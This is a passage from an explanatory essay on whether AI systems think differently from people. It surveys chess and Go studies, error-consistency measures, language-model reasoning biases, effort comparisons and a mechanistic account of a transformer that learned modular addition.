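One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster called the plan for another puzzle on the same concept "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

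### How much the grandmasters' gains show

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder check is less reassuring, because even if gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

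A larger weakness is the lack of a human control group. The AI student was compared with a copy trained on random positions, but no comparable group of grandmasters studied random positions or took both tests without studying in between. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, despite random allocation. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong already do so.

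The grandmasters may instead have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts, since the AI student, after studying one concept, also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters would still have learned this style from a machine, so their improvement, unlike one caused by easier puzzles, would count against the view that people can't learn AlphaZero's way of playing.

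The teachability filter also limits what the study can show. The filter kept concepts that another network could learn from examples, which did not guarantee that people could learn them. But if AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, many of them may be among the 97.6% that the researchers discarded. The experiment supports the conclusion that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual concepts, but it does not show how many.

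### Move 37 and the change in professional Go

Professional Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game became the standard example of machine creativity, and Hassabis (2026) still singles it out in *From games to biology and beyond*. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew shoulder hits but thought that playing one so far from the edge gave the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times.

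That estimate is about what people would play, so it supports the discovery claim but doesn't show whether they could understand the move once they had seen it. Evidence of their understanding has to come from what players did next.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after KataGo's preferred move. They scored each player's move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97.

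They measured novelty by finding the first move at which each game differed from every earlier game in the database. If an earlier game had opened with the same nine moves but none had opened with the same ten, the tenth move was the novel one. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so this game would score 50, and a game that differed sooner would score higher.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Novelty also rose sharply, as players left known sequences of moves earlier. Before the superhuman programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.10 points.

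Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analyzed 750,990 moves by 1,242 players and also found that professionals' moves improved after the first public release of such a program. Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed. KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect, because superhuman Go programs have weaknesses. Still, players very likely learned from the machines, because their play improved abruptly after decades of little change.

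### Reasons or copied moves

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. Move quality rose even among the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, which were about 60% of the total. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

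These results rule out pure memorisation, but players could have picked up the programs' patterns of play without knowing the reasons for them. In *AI Is Rewiring How the World’s Best Go Players Think* (2026), Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review reports that professionals train to reproduce AI moves even when they don't understand the thinking behind them. One top player told her that the AI seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol compared reproducing AI moves to copying from an answer key.

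A high rate of agreement with a program does not by itself show that a player learned from it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. But players in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo about 40% of the time, and most of the 71 years in that data came before superhuman programs. The two figures may not cover the same parts of the game.

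A better test would change the position slightly so that the familiar AI move becomes a mistake. Only someone who had copied the move without knowing the reason for it would still play it. In the chess puzzle above, a researcher could remove the weakness near Black's king and see whether the grandmaster still sacrifices the queen.

Some players may pass this test without being able to explain their choices, much as native speakers notice grammatical errors without knowing the rule. Their success would refute the claim that humans cannot grasp the concept, but they would still fail the reconstruction test, which also requires an explanation.

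### A strategy that people can learn but rarely find

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran an experiment with the controls that the chess and Go studies lacked. They paid 1,155 people to choose routes of ten moves through a network in which each move won or lost points. The obvious strategy is to take the largest immediate reward, which earns at most 2,000 points. The best strategy is to accept three early losses of 50 to reach seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650.

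The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation onwards, participants could see the scores of five earlier players and choose one to learn from. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned by trial and error, though participants did not know which players were machines. The other 15 populations contained only people.

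Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and in nine of those, at least some people in every later generation used it, long after the machines had gone. Each network was new to the player, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these later generations also described the strategy in writing, compared with almost none in the human-only populations.

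People in the human-only groups struggled to find the strategy, but people in the mixed groups could learn it from the machines. The machines' advantage was mainly experience, since they had trained on 1,000 networks before demonstrating their strategy, while the people in the first generation had tried six. The machines did not plan ahead, because their input included only the moves immediately available. A person with as much practice might well have found the same strategy, so this looks like a difference in degree.

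Like the chess study, the experiment used a strategy selected for being learnable. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. They therefore designed a task that was easier than that, but not so easy that people solved it without help. The result shows that people can learn a strategy they would almost never discover, not that they can learn whatever a machine discovers.

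### The alien space of science

Research ideas can also be easy to understand but unlikely to occur to anyone. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for research directions that make sense given existing work but that no current group of researchers is well placed to propose. They searched for such directions in 16,068 papers about language models.

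They first used a language model to break the papers into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. They then trained two small models. One estimates coherence, which is how plausible it is that a set of ideas would appear together in one paper. The other estimates availability, which is how close the set is to the past work of some group of authors. The researchers ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three ideas by the formula

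score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

where both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average and β sets how much weight unavailability gets. With β at 0.7, a combination that is 1 standard deviation above average in coherence and 2 in unavailability scores 0.3 + 1.4, or 1.7. One that is 2 above in coherence but only 0.5 in unavailability scores 0.95. The method therefore prefers the first, although it looks less like an ordinary paper.

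To check the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and compared its predictions with papers from 2025. Those papers contained 2,424 different combinations. A random list of 10,000 would include about 21 of them, while a list based on coherence alone included 762. When unavailability had a weight of 0.4, the list included 453. In 40 of those, the parts had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

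One of the 2025 papers, on a way to make language models produce text faster, rose from 1,489th place to first among 1.14 million combinations when unavailability had a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. People reached the idea without this system, so humans could think of it. Every idea in the system also comes from a published paper, and in the final step a language model turns each combination into a short proposal. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated a sample of these proposals as highly, on average, as proposals based on combinations chosen by Claude Opus 4.7.

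With unavailability weighted at 0.9, the list included no combinations from 2025. People may take longer to reach these ideas, or the ideas may be bad, but neither would make them incomprehensible. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Xeno-Interpretability*, pointing out that people can express and evaluate an "alien" scientific idea once someone has formulated it, but could not do this with a xeno-representation.

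The study also gives some evidence that language models don't naturally think of things people wouldn't. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude for 300 combinations in separate conversations, the results amounted to only about 57 distinct ideas. The researchers had to build a special system to get away from familiar ideas, and it produced the equivalent of 225.

### A decisive teaching experiment

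A stronger version of the chess study would first check each extracted concept vector by suppressing it inside the program and confirming that the program stopped finding the relevant moves. Researchers would then choose concepts at random from those that passed this check and the novelty filter, including some that an AI student had failed to learn. This would avoid testing only the concepts that are easiest to teach.

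They would next assign strong players at random to four groups, with equal study time for the first three.

| Group | What the players study | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine concept | Examples of the concept, with the program's solutions | To see whether people can learn the concept |
| Human concept | Examples of an unfamiliar human idea, chosen and taught by human experts | To check that the players can learn something this hard in the time allowed |
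| Random positions | Positions from the program's games, with its solutions | To measure the effect of getting used to the program's style |
| No lessons | Nothing | To measure the effect of taking the test twice |

The human experts might teach a concept from a specialised type of endgame that the players had never studied. Before the lessons, the players should fail the human and machine puzzles about equally often. The experts should also use the same format as the machine lessons, with worked examples and no explanation in words. Otherwise, the players might do better on the human concept only because it was explained to them.

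Afterwards, all the players would solve new puzzles of every type, mixed with altered positions in which the concept's usual move is a mistake, and explain their answers. If each player solved 12 puzzles and scores typically varied by about 19 percentage points between players, roughly 25 players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. There are enough grandmasters for a study of this size, though not enough world champions.

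The concept claim predicts that players who study the machine concept will do no better on its puzzles than players who study random positions, while players who study the human concept will improve on the puzzles for that concept. If players learn the machine concept more slowly than the human one, the difference is one of degree. If they solve the new puzzles but fail on the altered positions, they have probably copied a type of move without learning when it works. The researchers should publish these predictions before the experiment, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

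If the players fail to learn the machine concept, the researchers should give them more time, then let them play out alternatives against the program, then have them coached by experts who have studied the concept for months. A second team should also extract the concept by a different method and choose its own examples. If the players still failed but continued to learn equally difficult human ideas, poor teaching would be a much less likely explanation.

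## Comparing the errors and effort of humans and machines

Comparing the mistakes of people and machines is simpler than teaching people a machine's concept, which researchers must first extract from the machine. For a comparison, people and machines only have to attempt the same problems. Comparing mistakes also tests the procedure claim more directly, because different procedures tend to go wrong in different places.

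Several procedures can often produce the same correct answer. Suppose a child works out that 58 − 32 = 26. The child may understand subtraction, or may just be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which also gives 26. On 52 − 38, proper subtraction gives 14, but the shortcut gives 26 again. A teacher can tell from that mistake which method the child used, but couldn't tell from any number of correct answers to problems like the first.

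### Signature testing

Animal researchers faced this problem long before anyone compared people with language models. New Caledonian crows, for example, can pull up meat that hangs from a perch on a string. They might foresee that pulling will raise the meat, or they might keep pulling because they see it getting closer. In 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues restricted the birds' view of the rising meat, and the crows did worse. Their earlier success fitted both explanations, but the drop in performance favours the second.

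In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022), Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend the same method for machines. In signature testing, researchers look for errors, biases and other patterns that one procedure would produce and another would not. The paper contrasts this with success-testing, in which researchers mainly check whether a subject solves the problem. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015), Taylor had already blamed success-testing for a century of debate about animal minds that made little progress. Fagot's baboon experiment works as a signature test because the baboons' failure with two different icons suggested that they were judging variety.

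A signature can distinguish only between procedures the researcher has thought of, and some other procedure may produce the same error. The researcher should also make the prediction in advance, as in any test of the claim.

### Error consistency

The simplest signature is the list of items that a solver gets wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare two such lists. It counts how often two solvers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

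κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two solvers each get 80% of items right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 0.50. The table shows what this means for 100 items.

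| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 32 | 68% | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 30 | 70% | 0.06 |
| 72 | 12 | 16 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate solvers, as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement if it answered the rest independently. For example, if one solver copied half the answers and agreed by chance on 68% of the others, the two would agree on 50% + 34% = 84% of all items, and κ would be 0.50.

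Two solvers can have a high κ even if they use different procedures. A badly blurred photograph is hard for almost any procedure, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct solvers appear to share an error. A low κ is also ambiguous if the errors are random slips, because two people who use the same method will slip on different items.

### Errors in recognising images

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional image-recognition networks. In one experiment, ten people and the networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain's visual system, had an average κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that people and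 these networks very likely used different strategies.

Klein and colleagues later reanalysed results of this kind and found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many reported differences between networks may be noise. Even with 400 trials, the margin of uncertainty around κ can span 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines.

They also showed that unequal accuracy distorts the measure. If a machine gets 95% of items right and a person 80%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, even if the person misses every item the machine misses. If the machine is perfect, κ is zero however many items the person gets right. A machine may therefore seem less human merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, which removes this distortion.

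More recent networks make errors somewhat more like those of humans. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. Networks trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, had the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks resembled people under mild distortion, but much less under severe distortion. No model's errors matched a person's nearly as closely as two people's errors matched each other. These networks are several years old and much smaller than current chatbots that accept images, so the results may not apply to those chatbots.

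The differences in vision also aren't differences in kind. A network that relies on texture more than people do uses information that people can see too, and a person could learn to sort pictures by texture.

### Likely answers to unlikely questions

The best-known error signature of language models comes from their training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where only one answer is right and its likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu".

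GPT-4 decoded a shift cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% and 53%, respectively. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, which is more than 100 times rarer. In one case, the message said that something had not been planned from the beginning, and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

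Someone who shifted each letter separately and slipped would usually produce a misspelt word, not a fluent sentence with a different meaning. GPT-4 seems to have made this mistake by combining partial information about the letters with common patterns in English.

The effect became smaller in reasoning models but did not disappear at once. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On another task, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But it used far more tokens for the second letters, so the rarity of a task may still affect effort even when it barely affects accuracy.

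People are also better at familiar sequences. Most can recite the months in calendar order within seconds, but need much longer to do it alphabetically. Readers overlook misprints when they expect a particular word. To find out whether GPT-4's errors differed from these in kind or only in degree, a researcher could give people the same ciphers with too little time to decode every letter. If they too began to write likely but wrong sentences, time pressure would explain the errors, rather than a different kind of thinking.

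### The encircling trick in Go

A weakness in Go programs is harder to explain by a lack of time. KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves, plays far better than any human. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a second program, trained solely to exploit KataGo, won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. A stronger version of the attacker could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

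KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it may rarely have met such rings. That is probably not the whole explanation, because further training did not cure the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies: training on positions that people had constructed, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version, usually with another form of the encircling trick.

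A person who lost a game this way would probably watch for rings of every shape afterwards. KataGo's failure to generalise is good evidence that it uses a different procedure from people to evaluate the safety of groups, but people might still be able to learn that procedure. People also have weaknesses that persist even when they know about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

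### Fallacies that people and models share

Language models also make many mistakes that look human. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. They easily reject the same reasoning when it concludes that mice are insects because both need oxygen. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect.

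*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on three kinds of problem. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the subject matter supported the logic. They differed on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Large models did much better than people on this task, and their errors followed a different pattern.

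More capable models can make mistakes that are more like those of humans. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on computer-generated problems based on a theory of human reasoning. According to the theory, people keep several alternatives in mind and discard some too quickly when they learn something new. For example, someone hears that a hand of cards contains either an ace and a king or a queen and a jack, and then learns that it contains an ace. If they discard the second alternative, they will conclude that there is a king, but the hand could contain an ace, a queen and a jack. Models that users rated more highly in head-to-head comparisons tended to make more of the errors that the theory predicts.

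Newer models also show this resemblance. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that the errors of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, fell into human-like categories. But order effects, where the sequence of the material changes the answers, were weaker and less consistent in the models than in people.

People and models may also find the same individual questions hard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested 120 people and eight open models on 160 short stories, with each person seeing 40. Given a story's beginning and ending, they chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. These figures imply that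 R1 missed about 17 items and that its κ with a typical participant was about 0.24. We would need the κ between pairs of participants to judge whether that is human-like.

Arthur argues that the shared errors are evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers would have made very few. But some of the 17 items may be ambiguous. They were selected because an earlier language model had the most trouble telling their paired explanations apart, and people's answers to them were close to chance. If the official answer to an item is doubtful, a person and a model can both choose the other answer without sharing a faulty way of reasoning.

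### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for similarity in *Centaur*. They trained a language model of the same name on the choices of more than 60,000 people. In a version that *Nature* published in 2025, they reported that in almost every experiment the model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

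Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but deny that this makes it a model of thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, much as Richardson and colleagues do, that matching outputs are not enough. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur provides no mechanism of cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people.

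The second objection suggests a control that could settle part of the dispute, which is to train the same language model on the choices of invented agents that follow rules no person uses. If the model predicted those choices as well as Centaur predicts human ones, Centaur's success would be very weak evidence that it reasons as people do. Centaur would probably make human-like errors whether or not it uses a human procedure, because Binz and colleagues trained it to reproduce human choices, including errors, so the likelihood ratio for those errors is close to 1.

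### Time and tokens

Researchers can also compare effort, which differs between problems even when every answer is correct. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) compared the time people took to answer with the number of tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering. The study counted tokens because a model's speed in seconds depends on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). It covered seven types of problem, from arithmetic to working out how one coloured grid becomes another.

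*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the time people took on problems with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between types of problem it was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven averages, and almost any measure of work would put simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other.

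Longer questions take longer to read, so part of the correlation within a type might reflect question length. Arthur controlled for question length in his experiment with stories, and the correlations for the seven reasoning models then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, and the difference between it and R1 could have been due to chance.

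Several critics doubt that the number of tokens measures effort. In an experiment by Vankov and colleagues, which Hu and Wang describe, GPT-OSS-120B wrote long passages even for 2 + 2, and changing its effort setting hardly affected its accuracy in five of six tasks. A computer scientist told Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that one can remove much of the text without loss. Another critic, Dujmović, objected that similar patterns of behaviour do not imply a shared mechanism. In reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation but did not claim it shows that humans and machines use the same algorithm.

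More detailed comparisons make the resemblance harder to dismiss. Hu and Wang tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings, and the match with people's times hardly changed between settings. In arithmetic, people were reliably slower at sums that required carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. GPT-OSS-120B also used more tokens for sums that required carrying when the numbers were digits, and the smaller model matched the human pattern less well. A general habit of writing more when a question looks difficult would not obviously produce this pattern.

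Even so, a correlation with difficulty is weak evidence of a shared procedure. *GIM* (2026) found that essentially every model it tested used more tokens on harder questions. A conventional search program also takes longer on many problems that people find hard. To make the correlation stronger evidence, researchers would need to show that reasoning models match people's times better than such programs do.

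### Giving up and carrying on

People and models may find the same problems hard but respond to the difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. This comparison separates a problem's difficulty from how a solver responds to it.

The clearest result came from 400 coloured-grid puzzles. People who solved a puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it, but models that failed a puzzle tended to write more than models that solved it. A set of questions about everyday intuitions gave a similar pattern, though the result for humans was statistically uncertain. The third task, on relations between things, gave mixed results, and each model made only five to eight errors on it.

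Wang's explanation is that some people give up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts at the grid puzzles, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models, by contrast, often keep writing when they are making no progress. *OckBench* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI's reasoning models often wrote a great deal on problems they rarely solved.

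This difference in behaviour is real, but it probably comes from motivation. A volunteer in an online experiment has other things to do, and may reasonably abandon a puzzle after a minute. A model has no competing tasks, and its developers have rewarded it for reaching correct answers. Researchers could test this explanation by paying people well for each puzzle they solve and penalising the model during training for each token it uses. If people then persisted longer and models gave up sooner, incentives would explain the difference.

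### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that many such comparisons are unfair. He borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in particular circumstances. A gap in performance may come from the circumstances rather than a difference in competence, so Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar constraints, as a biologist would when comparing two species.

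His own work with Zhenglong Zhou shows how much this can matter. Researchers had produced meaningless patterns that image-recognition networks confidently labelled as familiar objects, which seemed to show that machines see very differently from people. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen, and they did much better than chance. People had not called the patterns familiar objects because they could say that a pattern merely looked like an object, while the networks had to choose a label.

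Comparisons can also mislead when people and models receive different instructions. In some experiments, people received training before judging sentences with several nested clauses, but language models did not. Lampinen found that large models did better than the people when given a short prompt with a few examples. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a similar effect with shift ciphers. Instructions that apparently helped models handle letters that wrap around from Z to A produced the largest gains on rare shifts. The instructions improved Llama 3.1 405B's performance but made GPT-4o's worse.

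Time limits and tools also affect the comparison. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. This makes for a fairer comparison with a network that processes a picture in one pass, but it also means that the human errors are those people make when hurried. A model that can write and run a program will decode any shift cipher perfectly, as will a person with a decoding wheel. If researchers allow one side a tool, they have to allow the other an equivalent, or the result will mainly reflect the tool.

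In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something irrelevant, such as the format of the question, may have caused the failure. The other, which resembles Gilestro's mimicry trap, is to conclude that a model's successful method isn't real competence because people do not use it.

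McCoy and colleagues raise the opposite concern about human-centred tests. Psychologists designed these tests around human abilities and biases, so they are good at finding what people and models share but tend to miss errors that only models make. A study that uses only such tests will probably overstate how similar models are to people. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by deriving their predictions from how developers train models.

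Training on human data is the largest problem for evidence that language models think like humans. The models learn from text in which people commit fallacies, complain about hard problems and explain easy ones briefly. A model could pick up these patterns without reasoning as people do. Testing it on newly generated problems prevents it from repeating memorised answers, but it could still repeat general habits learned from the text.

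One result suggests that imitation does not fully explain why models' effort matches people's. Hu and Wang describe experiments in which developers trained smaller models to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The match between the number of tokens a model used and the time people took fell from 0.64 in the stronger model to 0.34 in the imitators, although their reasoning looked much the same. Copying the text evidently does not preserve the pattern of effort, which seems to depend on training that rewards correct answers.

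### Strange errors and missing experience

An error can look alien just because the solver has had unusual experience. Language models receive words in chunks and have read far more about some ciphers than others. A person who had spent a lifetime decoding messages with each letter shifted by 13 places, and had never seen a shift of 12, might make odd mistakes too. Such a difference comes from training, so it counts as a difference of degree.

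Researchers can test whether an error comes from inexperience by supplying the missing experience. If the error disappears after practice and does not return in new forms, it was probably due to inexperience. KataGo's weakness did return in new forms, which makes it more significant than a miscounted letter. Researchers can also test whether people with experience closer to the machine's would make the same error. For example, they could teach volunteers an invented script in which some symbols are a hundred times more common than others, and see whether the volunteers begin to misread rare symbols as common ones.

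Comparison is also difficult because the models change quickly. In the best-known puzzle about intuition, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 study, found that such errors appeared as OpenAI's models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Anyone who had tested the models a year earlier might have concluded that they shared people's tendency to give the quick, intuitive answer.

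Errors in AI image descriptions have changed in a similar way. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that older systems often recognised an important object in a picture but didn't mention it, while newer systems seldom made this error.

Even the same model may show different biases at different settings. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested how much small changes in presentation, such as marking one option as the default, affect a model's choices. More reasoning reduced this effect in the strongest models but did not eliminate it. A claim about a model's errors therefore has to specify the model's version, effort setting and tools.

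This is a particular problem for the evidence from GPT-4 and o1, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Reasoning training and access to code may have removed most of the errors that McCoy and colleagues found. But a model can avoid those errors by running a decoding program, so their disappearance would not show that models have begun to think like people. A new comparison would need problems that current models fail but people solve about half the time. Many standard tests now contain few such problems.

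## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have to look inside a model once it gets almost every question right, because its errors no longer reveal much about how it works. Its correct answers don't reveal much either, because different mechanisms can produce them, as Konigsberg argues in *Beyond Behavior* (2026). The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that could converse as well as a person by looking up every reply in an enormous table, without working anything out.

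Konigsberg thinks no purely behavioural test can overcome this problem. He is right about tests that only count correct answers, but other kinds of behaviour can reveal a lot about a procedure, as two of his own examples show. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, which suggests they were turning the object in their minds. More recently, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. This suggests the models relied partly on the wording of the problems.

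Behaviour alone cannot always show whether an AI thinks differently in kind from humans. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that some rival accounts of the mind predict exactly the same behaviour. With a neural network, researchers can do more than observe behaviour. They can change some of the network's numbers and see what effect this has.

### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known example of a fully explained network is a small transformer that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

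The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, so it must have learned a general method.

A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. A clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 o'clock is a turn of 240 degrees from the top and 7 o'clock is a turn of 210 degrees. Together, the turns make 450 degrees, which is a full circle plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, since 8 + 7 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3.

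The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 240 and 210 degrees, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.866 and the sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees.

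Finally, the network gives each possible answer C a score of cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C is correct. On the clock, 3 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 o'clock scores −1.

With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network therefore does the calculation at five speeds, at which each step of one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions around the circle. At the first speed, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost one full turn. At the second speed, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five speeds count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

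Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A formula that adds up the scores at the five speeds explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. More importantly, when they removed the five speeds from the calculation, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the other speeds instead slightly improved its performance.

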